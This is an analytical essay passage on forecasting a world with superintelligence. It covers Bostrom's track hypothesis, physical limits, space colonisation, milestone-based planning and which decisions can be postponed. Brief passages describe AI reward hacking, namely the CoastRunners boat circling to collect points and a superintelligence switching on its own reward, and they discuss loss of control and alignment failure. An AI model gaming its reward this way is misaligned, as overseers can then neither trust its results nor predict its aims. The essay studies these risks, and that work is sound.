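All this concerns the near future. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes questions that opened between 7 January and 15 April 2026 and closed by the end of May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A system can join the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts. Bots that equal skilled people over a few weeks or months make good forecasts much cheaper, but they don't yet let anyone forecast further ahead. Nobody has yet shown that bots can beat the best people over one year and then over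 five. If they did, the forecasting horizon would move outwards as forecasters improved, so it would not be a fixed barrier.

AI is also weaker at conditional forecasts, the kind that matter most here. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasts. The experts Alexander spoke to expected steady improvement but thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters. He also reports that AI forecasters, like human ones, keep underestimating AI itself.

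One reason may be that forecasters favor the status quo. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give it extra weight, "since the world changes slowly most of the time", and two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in its spring tournament did resolve to "no". A forecaster who follows this advice will do well in most fields and most years, but will expect developments too late whenever change speeds up.

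## What could still be predicted about a world that contains superintelligence?

Forecasts about a world that contains superintelligence can't rely much on the status quo, so they have to rest on something that would survive the change. Philosophers, physicists and economists have suggested several candidates: the laws of physics, the long-run course of technology, the advantages of expanding into space, competition, and the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence. All of these give conditional forecasts without dates. The Unpredictability claim already makes an exception for whatever follows directly from physics, so only the other candidates could refute it.

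### What physics and mathematics rule out

In the 1998 discussion, Nielsen listed things that even a dominant AI could not do, including sending a signal faster than light. Special relativity implies that anyone who could do this could also send messages into the past, and there is no evidence that either is possible. So if a superintelligence appeared on Earth tomorrow, we could be nearly certain that nothing it did would affect a planet 200 light years away before late 2226.

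Nielsen also mentioned quantum cloning. In 1982 two groups of physicists noticed that no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and the proof is short. A quantum system can be in a state A, a state B, or a combination of the two, A + B. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what a machine does to A + B is the sum of what it does to A and what it does to B. Suppose a machine turns A into two copies, AA, and turns B into BB. Given A + B, it must then produce AA + BB. But two true copies of A + B would be

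(A + B)(A + B) = AA + AB + BA + BB,

which is a different state. Physicists had known everything this proof requires since the 1920s, yet it took them about half a century to see it. Nielsen concluded that we could learn a good deal more about the limits on future technology without discovering any new physics.

Nielsen's example from computer science is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a circuit of simple logic gates from a compressed description. A few hundred symbols can specify more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that the time needed to solve the problem grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. Nielsen wrote that the proof also covers quantum computers, but the standard proof covers only conventional computers that make no random choices. Most experts expect the result to hold more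 widely.

Limits of this kind are very hard to overcome with more computing power. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that the whole universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps. If a computer had run at that speed since the Big Bang, the largest problem it could have finished by now would be size 357. Kurzweil mentions speculative theories that would allow 10¹²⁰ calculations per second, but that would raise the limit only to 457.

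But a superintelligence might rarely need to solve such a problem exactly. It could accept an approximate answer, or choose a plan that avoids the problem. Nielsen also noted that computer scientists had not settled most of the important questions about which problems are hard, so many tasks may have a shortcut that nobody has found.

Vinge accepted Nielsen's examples. He had once suggested that any goal humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity, but he now agreed that some clear goals would not be. He still expected extreme successes elsewhere.

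### What technology might eventually reach

Physical limits leave many capabilities possible. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that civilization will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He called this the Technological Completion Conjecture.

One view is that decisions about research mostly affect the order in which capabilities arrive. If governments stop funding a technology, instruments and theories continue to improve in other fields, until even a tiny effort is enough to develop it. We can also identify some of these capabilities long before anyone can build them. The engineer Eric Drexler used the term "theoretical applied science" for using established physical laws and computer simulations to study machines we can't yet build. Konstantin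 Tsiolkovsky did something similar in 1903, when he showed on paper that rockets could reach orbit, 54 years before one did.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, perhaps because it needs an enormously complex system that engineers can't build by trial and error or test in parts. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues.

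The condition that research continues might also fail. Bostrom argues that humanity could hardly give up technological development for good, because it would have to restrain every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years. A superintelligence in control of the world might be able to impose that restraint. It might also stop doing research once it had every capability its aims required.

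The conjecture covers capabilities, not how they are used, which Bostrom thinks is often much harder to predict. For example, the Soviet Union designed a hydrogen bomb with a yield of about 100 megatons but chose to test it at half that.

### Expansion into space

In 1998 Bostrom predicted, with reasonable confidence, that a superintelligence would colonize space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

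*Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) had already explained how and why a civilization would colonize space. It would send von Neumann probes, machines that build copies of themselves from whatever material they find. A single probe would be enough, since each copy could send out more. The motive hardly depends on what the civilization values, because more matter and energy would let it have more of almost anything. Expansion would also be a precaution against an aggressive civilization that might otherwise arrive first. Bostrom rejected the popular argument that a civilization must expand because its sun will die, since a dying sun is only a reason to move to one other star.

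At a tenth of the speed of light, and ignoring stops, the sphere would have a radius of 100 light years after a thousand years. It would cover our galaxy in less than a million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so older civilizations would have had plenty of time to reach us, but we see no sign of them. This puzzle is called Fermi's paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, asked Vinge whether he saw any evidence that we were heading toward a singularity. Vinge answered with this paradox, suggesting that other civilizations might have become so weird that there was no way to interact with them. He found this increasingly plausible because he could see us "becoming weird" too. Three years later, however, Vinge wrote that self-destruction would explain the paradox better than the singularity does.

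Bostrom disagreed with the suggestion about weirdness. He thought an extremely unlikely step in evolution was a better explanation of the empty sky than restraint by every civilization. Suppose ten civilizations in our galaxy had been able to expand, and each had an even chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that none of them did would be 1 in 1,024. It would be more reasonable to conclude that hardly any civilizations become able to expand, which is no evidence against the prediction that ours would expand if it could.

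But Bostrom also saw that their decisions might not be independent. If there is a sound reason to stay at home, every superintelligence might discover it. If all ten civilizations were bound to decide the same way, the chance that none expanded would be one in two. Some authors have suggested reasons, such as a wish to leave younger civilizations undisturbed, or a fear that self-copying machines would mutate and turn on their makers. Bostrom thought good error correction could deal with mutation.

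A writer on the website Centauri Dreams argues that even if advanced minds are inconspicuous, the biological societies they presumably started as should leave detectable traces, unless AI replaces such societies very quickly.

We therefore can't infer from the empty sky whether a superintelligence would expand. Expansion is a fairly good prediction for a machine whose goal is to have as much of something as possible, and a worse one for a machine with modest aims. A machine whose only goal was to look after one garden might still guard against distant rivals, but it could perhaps do so without filling the galaxy.

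### Competition among many minds

If there were several independent superintelligences, competition might make some of their behaviour predictable whatever they wanted. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that considerations of economic rationality would then apply.

His later example is uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. Copying an uploaded worker might take minutes or hours, so the supply of computers would be the main limit on the number of workers. Hanson argued in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, that wages would then fall to about the cost of running a copy. If computer time for one copy costs a dollar an hour and employers pay five, whoever runs another copy makes four dollars an hour, so people keep adding copies until competition drives the wage down to about a dollar. An economist can make this forecast without understanding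 what the copies think about.

Natural selection supports the forecast that most such minds would eventually care about multiplying. Suppose that 1 percent of them care only about multiplying and increase by 10 percent a year, while the rest have other interests and increase by 5 percent. The minority would make up half the population after about 99 years and 99 percent after about 198. If copying were fast enough for both groups to grow at these rates daily, the minority would reach 99 percent in less than seven months.

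These forecasts require many agents, none of which can suppress the others, and Bostrom suspected that there might be only one. Sandberg thought this unlikely. He argued that the owner of a new technology can become dominant only if it is far enough ahead to prevent any rival technology, can detect attempts to build one, and is willing to act even if desperate opponents retaliate. The United States had nuclear weapons first and could not stop other countries from getting them. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because a superintelligence, unlike an atomic bomb, could help design a better version of itself and so extend its lead.

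Vinge gave a reason to doubt that there would be separate agents. In a scenario from 1996, he compared superhuman minds to bacteria, which swap genes so freely that the boundaries between species almost disappear, and to companies, which can merge or break up. In that scenario, the losers of a contest would become part of later solutions instead of dying. Economists can model mergers, so their methods would still have some use. But if minds could combine as easily as they competed, it would be hard to say what counted as one worker or one population.

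### The track hypothesis

If one superintelligence did take control, its aims would largely determine what happened. Bostrom tried to predict the future from those aims with what he called the track hypothesis, an early version of which he posted to a mailing list in February 1997 as *Attractors and Values*. Combined with his comments of 1998, the argument runs as follows:

1. As science and technology advance, powerful agents become better able to make the world match their desires.
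2. They also become able to change their desires, so what matters most is their higher-order desires, or what they want to want.
3. The people who create the first superintelligence pass their values on to it, and it has no reason to change them.
4. Each basic value defines an end state, in which the world contains as much of that value as possible.
5. Influential people hold only a few basic values, so there are only a few likely end states.
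6. Once the world is on course for one of these, it is unlikely to leave that course without major outside interference.

Bostrom called the end states "attractors" and the courses that lead to them "tracks". He illustrated the idea with a deliberately silly story in which every civilization like ours develops one of two religions. That religion takes over the Earth, then fills the universe with giant spinning prayer wheels in praise of its own god. A forecaster could narrow the future to two outcomes but could not say when or how either would happen.

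The list of basic values is short because most things people want are means to something else. People presumably play golf for fun, and Bostrom saw no reason to think they would insist on golf if they could have much more fun another way, without ill effects. His tentative list of attractors had six entries: the most pleasure, the average of what present people want to want, the deepest experiences, the most reproduction, the most practical power and safety, and annihilation. If all six were equally likely, about 2.6 bits of uncertainty would remain about the fate of everything within reach, which is less than a chess spectator's uncertainty about the next move.

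In *Re: After the Singularity*, a mailing list reply that July, Bostrom even wrote that one could argue that the higher-order desires of influential people at the time would determine all later development in a growing sphere around the Earth.

The weakest step is the assumption that the machine will share its makers' values. In 1998 Bostrom treated a mismatch as the result of a serious mistake. He could imagine a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but he could not see why anyone would build one. He later took the danger much more seriously. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarizes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as saying that there is no special reason to think a superintelligence would share any of our goals.

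Experience with real AI systems supports the later view. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They rewarded it for scoring points and expected it to learn to finish the race. Instead it learned to circle in a lagoon and keep hitting the same targets, which earned more points. Bostrom had argued in 1997 that a superintelligence whose only goal was reward, and which could alter its own workings, would abandon its tasks and switch the reward on directly. We could then predict very little about its behavior from its makers' values.

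Other results are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and this cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. So developers can sometimes instil values that carry over to new situations, but a good score doesn't prove that they have succeeded. People could also still test and retrain these models, which might not be true of a superintelligence.

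A machine with unintended aims might still push the world steadily towards some end state, so the idea of tracks could still apply. But forecasters would no longer have a short list of candidates. If a thousand aims were equally likely, forecasters would face about ten bits of uncertainty instead of 2.6. There might also be no single end state to predict if the makers, or several machines, compromised between many values.

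### The destination and the journey

If the track hypothesis is even roughly right, the distant future could be easier to predict than the years just after superintelligence arrives. Bostrom compares this to a traveller whose position is very hard to predict one hour into her journey, although we can be confident that she will have reached her destination after five hours.

Suppose the world could be in any of 64 equally likely situations ten years after the first superintelligence, and 32 of them lead to one end state and 32 to another. A forecaster then has six bits of uncertainty about the tenth year but only one about the end state, because situations that differ greatly in the tenth year can still end the same way. Similarly, the winner of a long chess match is easier to predict than the winner of a short one. In a chaotic system, by contrast, small differences grow until they ruin the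 forecast.

Some of Bostrom's long-range forecasts don't depend on the track hypothesis. In one possible future, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. If each cycle has a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to a radically different condition, the chance that the pattern lasts 50 cycles is about half of one percent. The longer the period, the safer it is to predict that the pattern will have ended, provided the chance of leaving it doesn't shrink too quickly. Over still longer periods, he suggests, the future of humanity may be mainly a question for cosmology.

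The outcome of superintelligence might be easier to predict than the events leading up to it, and neither view of the singularity fits this possibility well. If prediction always got harder further into the future, the outcome could not be easier to predict than the earlier events. If the singularity made everything after it unpredictable, we could not predict the outcome at all. But we can predict where a traveller will end up only because we know where she is going. If we don't know a superintelligence's aims, we might be able to predict only very general things, such as that the world won't stay as it is now.

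### How much such predictions tell us

Kurzweil defended this kind of reasoning by comparing the singularity to a black hole. He agreed that it was difficult to see past the singularity, and asked how people could imagine what a civilization with vastly more computing power would think and do. But in the *Epilogue* he pointed out that we can draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. He added that they give off a faint glow, known as Hawking radiation, which is thought to carry coded information about what is inside.

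This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks we can know nothing about a place we can't visit. But physicists trust their calculations about black holes because they have tested the underlying theory on planets, stars and light. Nobody has tested a theory of superintelligent minds in this way. What physicists can learn about a particular black hole is also very limited. According to general relativity, anyone outside a black hole that has settled down can measure only three of its properties: mass, spin and electric charge. A black hole formed from a star could look exactly like one formed from an equal mass of encyclopedias.

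Forecasts about superintelligence have the same weakness. In a world where nothing travels faster than light and probes spread through the galaxy, people could be flourishing or extinct. Nielsen was not sure that we could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast in our own society. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that speculations about the detailed features of a posthuman world "are likely to fail".

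He had also conceded in 1998 that we might know a superintelligence's goal without being able to work out what would achieve it, or what living in the result would be like. For example, if the goal were to maximize pleasure, we still could not say what physical arrangement would do so, or whether it would include any human beings. A forecast that narrows the future to a few end states could help people who can still influence which one comes about, but it would not show whether humans would be part of it, which most of them would ask first.

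A more basic doubt is whether the laws behind these forecasts would hold. Vinge warned that some of the barriers we regard as immutable "may simply be misconceptions on our part". In the same discussion, Broderick thought that perhaps only game theory and the laws of physics would still offer guidance after the singularity. Yudkowsky expected that neither game theory nor the large-scale laws of physics would remain a basis for prediction.

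A claim that something is impossible is much more reliable when it comes from a well-tested general law than when it comes from our failure to think of a method. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably not shone for 100 million years, because no energy source he knew of could have lasted that long. It has shone for about 4.6 billion years, powered by nuclear fusion. Kelvin's limit depended on a list of known energy sources, and he allowed that there might be others. The speed of light is a stronger limit because relativity applies it to every mechanism, including those nobody has thought of. A superintelligence could get around it only if relativity were wrong in the relevant circumstances.

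We could predict much more about human lives if a superintelligence left human affairs alone. Nielsen thought this quite possible, since very intelligent beings need not want to rule, and he pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth because they mostly dominate different things. If superintelligent machines similarly had little interest in what people need, parts of human life might remain as predictable as they are today. Vinge agreed that such machines might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process information faster. But he worried that second- and third-rate superhuman minds might still be stuck on Earth with us.

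## How should one forecast and plan if progress may suddenly speed up?

As Bostrom objected in 1998, if we could predict nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well. For example, a government might have to choose between spending money on AI safety research and on roads. If its choice didn't change how likely any future after the singularity was, it should build the roads, because people could at least use them before then.

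The claim that the singularity is totally unpredictable may discourage planning, but that doesn't make it false. Someone who accepted it could still plan to delay the singularity or bring it forward, depending on whether they preferred the world they know to a random draw from all the worlds that physics allows, but they could not aim for a good singularity rather than a bad one.

None of this follows if the future merely becomes harder to predict. Suppose safety research raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent. The outcome is still almost as uncertain as a coin toss. Yet if eight billion lives depend on it, the extra percentage point is equivalent, on average, to saving 80 million of them. With stakes this high, a small difference in the chances is enough to guide planners, provided they know which option has the better chance. If the research were as likely to lower the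 chance by a point as to raise it, Bostrom's objection would apply again.

Hanson thought the word "unknowable" was already harmful. He called it "a mental block" and repeated Sandberg's comparison with "the Will of God". He complained that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds despite his doubts, and that if the takeoff is soft, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so".

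He attached that condition because a soft takeoff would give people years to use what they had worked out. Vinge wrote in 2005 that a hard takeoff was "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves". This seems right about planning during the event, but too pessimistic about planning before it. Engineers can build houses that survive an earthquake without being able to predict the day it will strike, because they know roughly what earthquakes do. A planner who fears a hard takeoff likewise needs at least a rough idea of what it would do.

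### Two branches and their average

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that progress will become ten times faster five years from now, and that otherwise it will continue at today's pace. Without the speed-up, the next ten years bring ten years' worth of progress. With it, they bring five ordinary years and then fifty years' worth, or 55 in all. The average is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 55 = 23.5,

which describes neither future. A university that designed its courses for 23.5 years' worth of progress would have prepared for more than twice too much change or less than half enough. The average is useful to someone whose gains are proportional to total progress, as an investor's might be, but few plans work like that.

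Real forecasts cover many possibilities, and a single date hides them just as badly. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 percent chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The forecast gives a 28 percent chance that such AI will arrive during the current American presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would probably be planning for the wrong one.

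The early and late branches also differ in what the world would look like. If AI transforms the world in 2028, Ord expects most of the leading companies and technologies to be the ones we know. By 2035, a financial crash might have removed today's leading AI companies, and American export controls might have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. A planner therefore has less time in the early branch than in the late one, but can picture the world more easily. A forecast averaged over both branches would lose this difference, along with most of the information a planner could use.

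For planning, Vinge divided possible futures into no singularity, a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff. If there is no singularity, extending past trends should work about as well as it does now. In a soft takeoff, governments and companies have time to react, so forecasters also have to predict their reactions. In a hard takeoff, they have almost no time to react, so the outcome depends on conditions when it begins: which computers are secure, who controls the most capable systems, and what goals those systems have learned.

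Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met. If progress does not speed up, we will never learn who was right about what a speedup would bring. Forecasters therefore get little practice at the forecasts that matter most here. AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they have been noticeably worse at conditional ones.

### Milestones instead of dates

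A dated forecast combines a claim about what leads to what with a claim about how fast it will happen. A speed-up can make the second claim wrong even if the first is right. Forecasters can separate the two by tying events to milestones. For example, they can predict that a new kind of drug will appear two years after machines can design and run laboratory experiments without help, rather than in 2036.

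The table applies this to the two branches above. It assumes that the speed-up affects technology but not diplomacy.

| Event | No speed-up | Ten times faster after year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First milestone, which needs 8 years' progress at today's pace | Year 8 | Year 5.3 |
| Second milestone, which needs 12 years' progress | Year 12 | Year 5.7 |
| A treaty that takes 6 years to negotiate | Year 6 | Year 6 |

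The average date of the second milestone is a little after year 10, when nothing in particular happens in either branch. The first milestone comes before the second in both branches, though the gap between them shrinks from four years to about five months. The order of events is therefore safer to forecast than their dates, as long as the events speed up together. The treaty doesn't speed up, so it comes first in one branch and last in the other. To have it in force before the first milestone in both branches, negotiators would have to start at least eight months earlier than planned, which in this example means before today.

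People can also use milestones to decide when to act. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is under way. They suggest agreeing beforehand on a "trigger point", such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. They also suggest that some rules take effect only at a milestone. For example, limits on claiming resources in space might begin once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Governments that disagree by decades about when this will happen could still sign such an agreement, and they would give up little if it never happened.

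People have to be able to recognise the milestone. Someone who measures researchers' work by lines of code will think AI has automated half of it much sooner than someone who counts decisions about which experiments to run. Ord compares general AI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers on the ground can plan for being inside it, but on the way up they can't say exactly when they enter. He prefers to define transformative AI by its effects, such as doubling the global rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable. These definitions work well for a deadline, but they would make poor triggers because the change would already have happened by the time anyone could confirm it.

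The longer people need to respond, and the faster progress might be by then, the earlier a trigger has to come. If a government needs two years to respond and progress might be ten times as fast as today, its trigger must come twenty years' worth of progress, at today's pace, before the danger. If the danger is closer than that, no future milestone gives enough warning, and the government has to prepare now.

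### Porter's matrix and Vinge's symptoms

Two branches are easy to keep apart, but the future could divide on many more questions. Mitchell Porter, another of the 1998 commentators, proposed organising these questions in a "scenario matrix". He suggested collecting all the scenarios for the singularity, including those in which it never happens, and finding the assumptions that distinguish them. Each assumption is treated as an answer to a question, and each question becomes an axis of the matrix. Each cell is then a combination of answers, and an empty cell is a kind of scenario that nobody has worked out.

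For example, the takeoff could be soft or hard, one group or many could control the first superintelligence, and its aims could be intended or unintended. A matrix of these possibilities has eight cells. MacAskill and Moorhouse complain that people who take an intelligence explosion seriously have concentrated on a few dangers, chiefly loss of control and engineered diseases. A matrix would make such neglect visible. If the takeoff is soft and many groups control machines with the intended aims, no machine escapes and no single ruler emerges, but there could still be a ruinous race for resources in space.

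Vinge liked the idea, although he noted that some scenario planners do better with three or four scenarios and a few wild cards. The matrix also grows quickly, so ten questions with three answers each give 59,049 cells. It doesn't show how likely any cell is, and it leaves out questions nobody has thought of, which may be the most important ones in a world with superhuman inventors. Planners can best use it to check whether they have overlooked a combination of things they already know about.

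Planners also need a way to tell which branch they are in. Vinge suggested watching for what he called symptoms, and in 1998 he listed several that would suggest a singularity was approaching. Engineers would build the largest systems by methods closer to biology than to ordinary programming, the best research groups would no longer be desperately short of scientists and engineers, and there would be "true, persistent technological unemployment", rather than jobs moving between industries. In 2005 he listed signs that the singularity was not arriving: large software projects failing, demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law, and software too weak to support radical hardware research.

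The biological methods are clearly in use now, since developers train the leading AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Demand for hardware has also kept up. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold under the usual statement of Moore's law, a doubling every two years.

Large software projects still fail, but Vinge expected some failures even on the way to a singularity, so they are hard to interpret. His underlying worry was that software's effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. In that case, each sevenfold increase in computing power would add the same amount of ability. In METR's data, an increase of about that size, counting better training methods as well as more chips, has instead doubled the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Vinge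 admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness", and another measure might show slower growth, but by this one his fear has not come true so far.

The symptoms that involve people are mostly missing. In March 2026 Ord still described double-digit unemployment caused by AI as possible by 2035. A year earlier, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that machine-learning researchers could greatly influence AI companies by choosing where to work. They would have little such influence if the companies could easily do without them. The symptoms seen in 2026 are therefore stronger evidence against Vinge's scenario in which software stalls than for an imminent takeoff.

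How much a symptom should change a forecast depends on how much more likely it is in one branch than in the other. A 30 percent chance of a speed-up is odds of 3 to 7. If lasting technological unemployment is five times as likely when a speed-up is coming, seeing it raises the odds to 15 to 7, or a chance of 68 percent. If failing software projects are one and a half times as likely when no speed-up is coming, a wave of failures lowers the chance only from 30 to 22 percent. Unemployment is the better evidence, but it may appear last because companies take time to reorganise, and a hard takeoff might be over before any change appeared in the statistics.

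Another of Vinge's exercises for finding symptoms is to pretend that it is 2050, that no singularity has happened, and that you have to explain why this was obvious all along. In *Which questions can't we punt?* (February 2026), Lizka, a researcher at the research group Forethought, suggests the opposite exercise, in which you imagine that you are one year into an intelligence explosion, that things have gone badly wrong, and ask what you wish you had understood earlier. Doing both makes it harder to assume one future and neglect the other.

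### Which decisions can wait?

If AI systems will soon be able to think about the later stages of a takeoff far better than we can, it might be sensible to leave that thinking to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some work. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today will matter only until that happens.

*Which questions can't we punt?* applies the same reasoning to strategy. It sets a cutoff a month or two after the world becomes able to do a hundred times as much strategic research as today. Its guess for the cutoff is about five years from now, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. It recommends that researchers concentrate on decisions people will have to make before the cutoff, such as how to maintain checks on political power as AI takes over more government jobs. They should normally postpone questions such as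 how to divide up the galaxies or design laws for living alongside superintelligent agents.

One critic replied in the comments that this reasoning justifies discounting such questions but not excluding them. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI will do so much work on a question that today's work becomes worthless, and a 50 percent chance that it will contribute nothing in time. Work done today then keeps half its expected value. That should influence the choice of what to study but doesn't settle it, since one question can easily be more than twice as important as another. If the chance that today's work becomes worthless is 90 percent, only a tenth of the value remains, and the case for waiting is much stronger. The critic thought such confidence was rarely justified, because AI might become good at engineering before philosophy, the people who need its advice might not have access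 to it, or they might need the answer sooner than expected.

A reply defended the higher figure with an analogy. Before the Industrial Revolution, people could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be much better at thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. They would have been right, but humanity had about two centuries to improve. The critic's discount seems the better policy when progress might be sudden, because a speed-up would bring forward the question as well as the help in answering it. It would also shorten the new forecasters' horizon, so they might be better than we are and still see fewer years ahead.

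Some decisions can't wait, even if better advice will be available later. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a deal in which the United States and China each promise to share the benefits of superintelligence if they build it first. While neither knows who will win, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to sign, and nobody knows when that will happen.

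Other decisions have to come early because they take a long time to carry out. Treaties need years of negotiation, politicians and company directors stay in office for years, and people need time to learn enough to use a superintelligence's advice. Another commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* said that systems for detecting and resisting new diseases would still take time to build, even though working out how to build them may become easy. Organisations are slow to build too. The first project listed in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* is an independent body to test the character of AI systems and hold developers to their own published standards.

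Some decisions about governing space could be made now and others left for later. *Which questions can't we punt?* would mostly postpone the subject, while MacAskill and Moorhouse want to act soon, because countries may make major new agreements around 2027 and the last important treaty has lasted almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. These positions are compatible if governments agree now that nobody may send settlement probes out of the Solar System without wide international consent, and wait for better advice before deciding who gets which stars. Agreeing to that restriction requires much less foresight than allocating the stars, because it keeps later choices open.

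All this assumes we will have a trustworthy superintelligence to ask. Greg Colbourn, commenting on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, objected that nobody has shown that people can align or control one. If he is right, the questions we postpone may never get answers that serve us. His objection most weakens plans that rely on postponement, and it strengthens the case for deciding beforehand whether to build a superintelligence at all.

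Some people would rather wait for evidence of danger before regulating AI. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who opposed a Californian AI safety bill because he did not want lawmakers to regulate new technologies on the basis of speculative risks. He had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for evidence would mean acting too late. The article points out that this view assumes clear evidence of danger will arrive well before a catastrophe is possible. That is a fair assumption when progress is slow. People learned to regulate cars, for example, from accidents that were bad but survivable. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord worries that if AI made five years' progress in one year, society could skip the weaker systems whose failures would have prompted new rules.

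Ball is right that precautions have a cost, and in the two-branch example seven out of ten would turn out to be unnecessary. But planners often don't need a precise probability to decide whether to take them. If a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10 in the fast branch, it is worth taking whenever the chance of a speed-up is above 10 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can agree to take it. It is worth arguing about the forecast only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as they do when the precaution costs 4 units and the threshold is 40 percent.

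Slow projects can also still be worth doing even if progress may suddenly speed up. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book might therefore lose a fifth of its expected value, which is a small loss if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker project. Wiblin reports that Ord wants some people to work on what could matter next year and others on what could matter in the 2040s, rather than have everyone prepare for every date or bet on the same one.

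Planners can also try to change how likely each branch is. In 2005 Vinge thought that banning research would be futile, and hoped that tools to amplify human intelligence would help people keep up with a takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, among other things, speeding up improvements in AI software now to leave less room for a sudden jump later. This would be dangerous if the extra improvements set off the jump, and nobody knows how many it would take to do that. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would end only if society found a compelling case for lifting it.

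*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* describes a compromise in which people develop AI of about human ability, use it to help with the world's major problems, and stop before an intelligence explosion. This would postpone many of the hardest questions, but someone would have to recognise the stopping point in time and have the power to enforce it. Governments would therefore need to agree on the milestone for stopping, the inspections and the penalties while progress was still slow.
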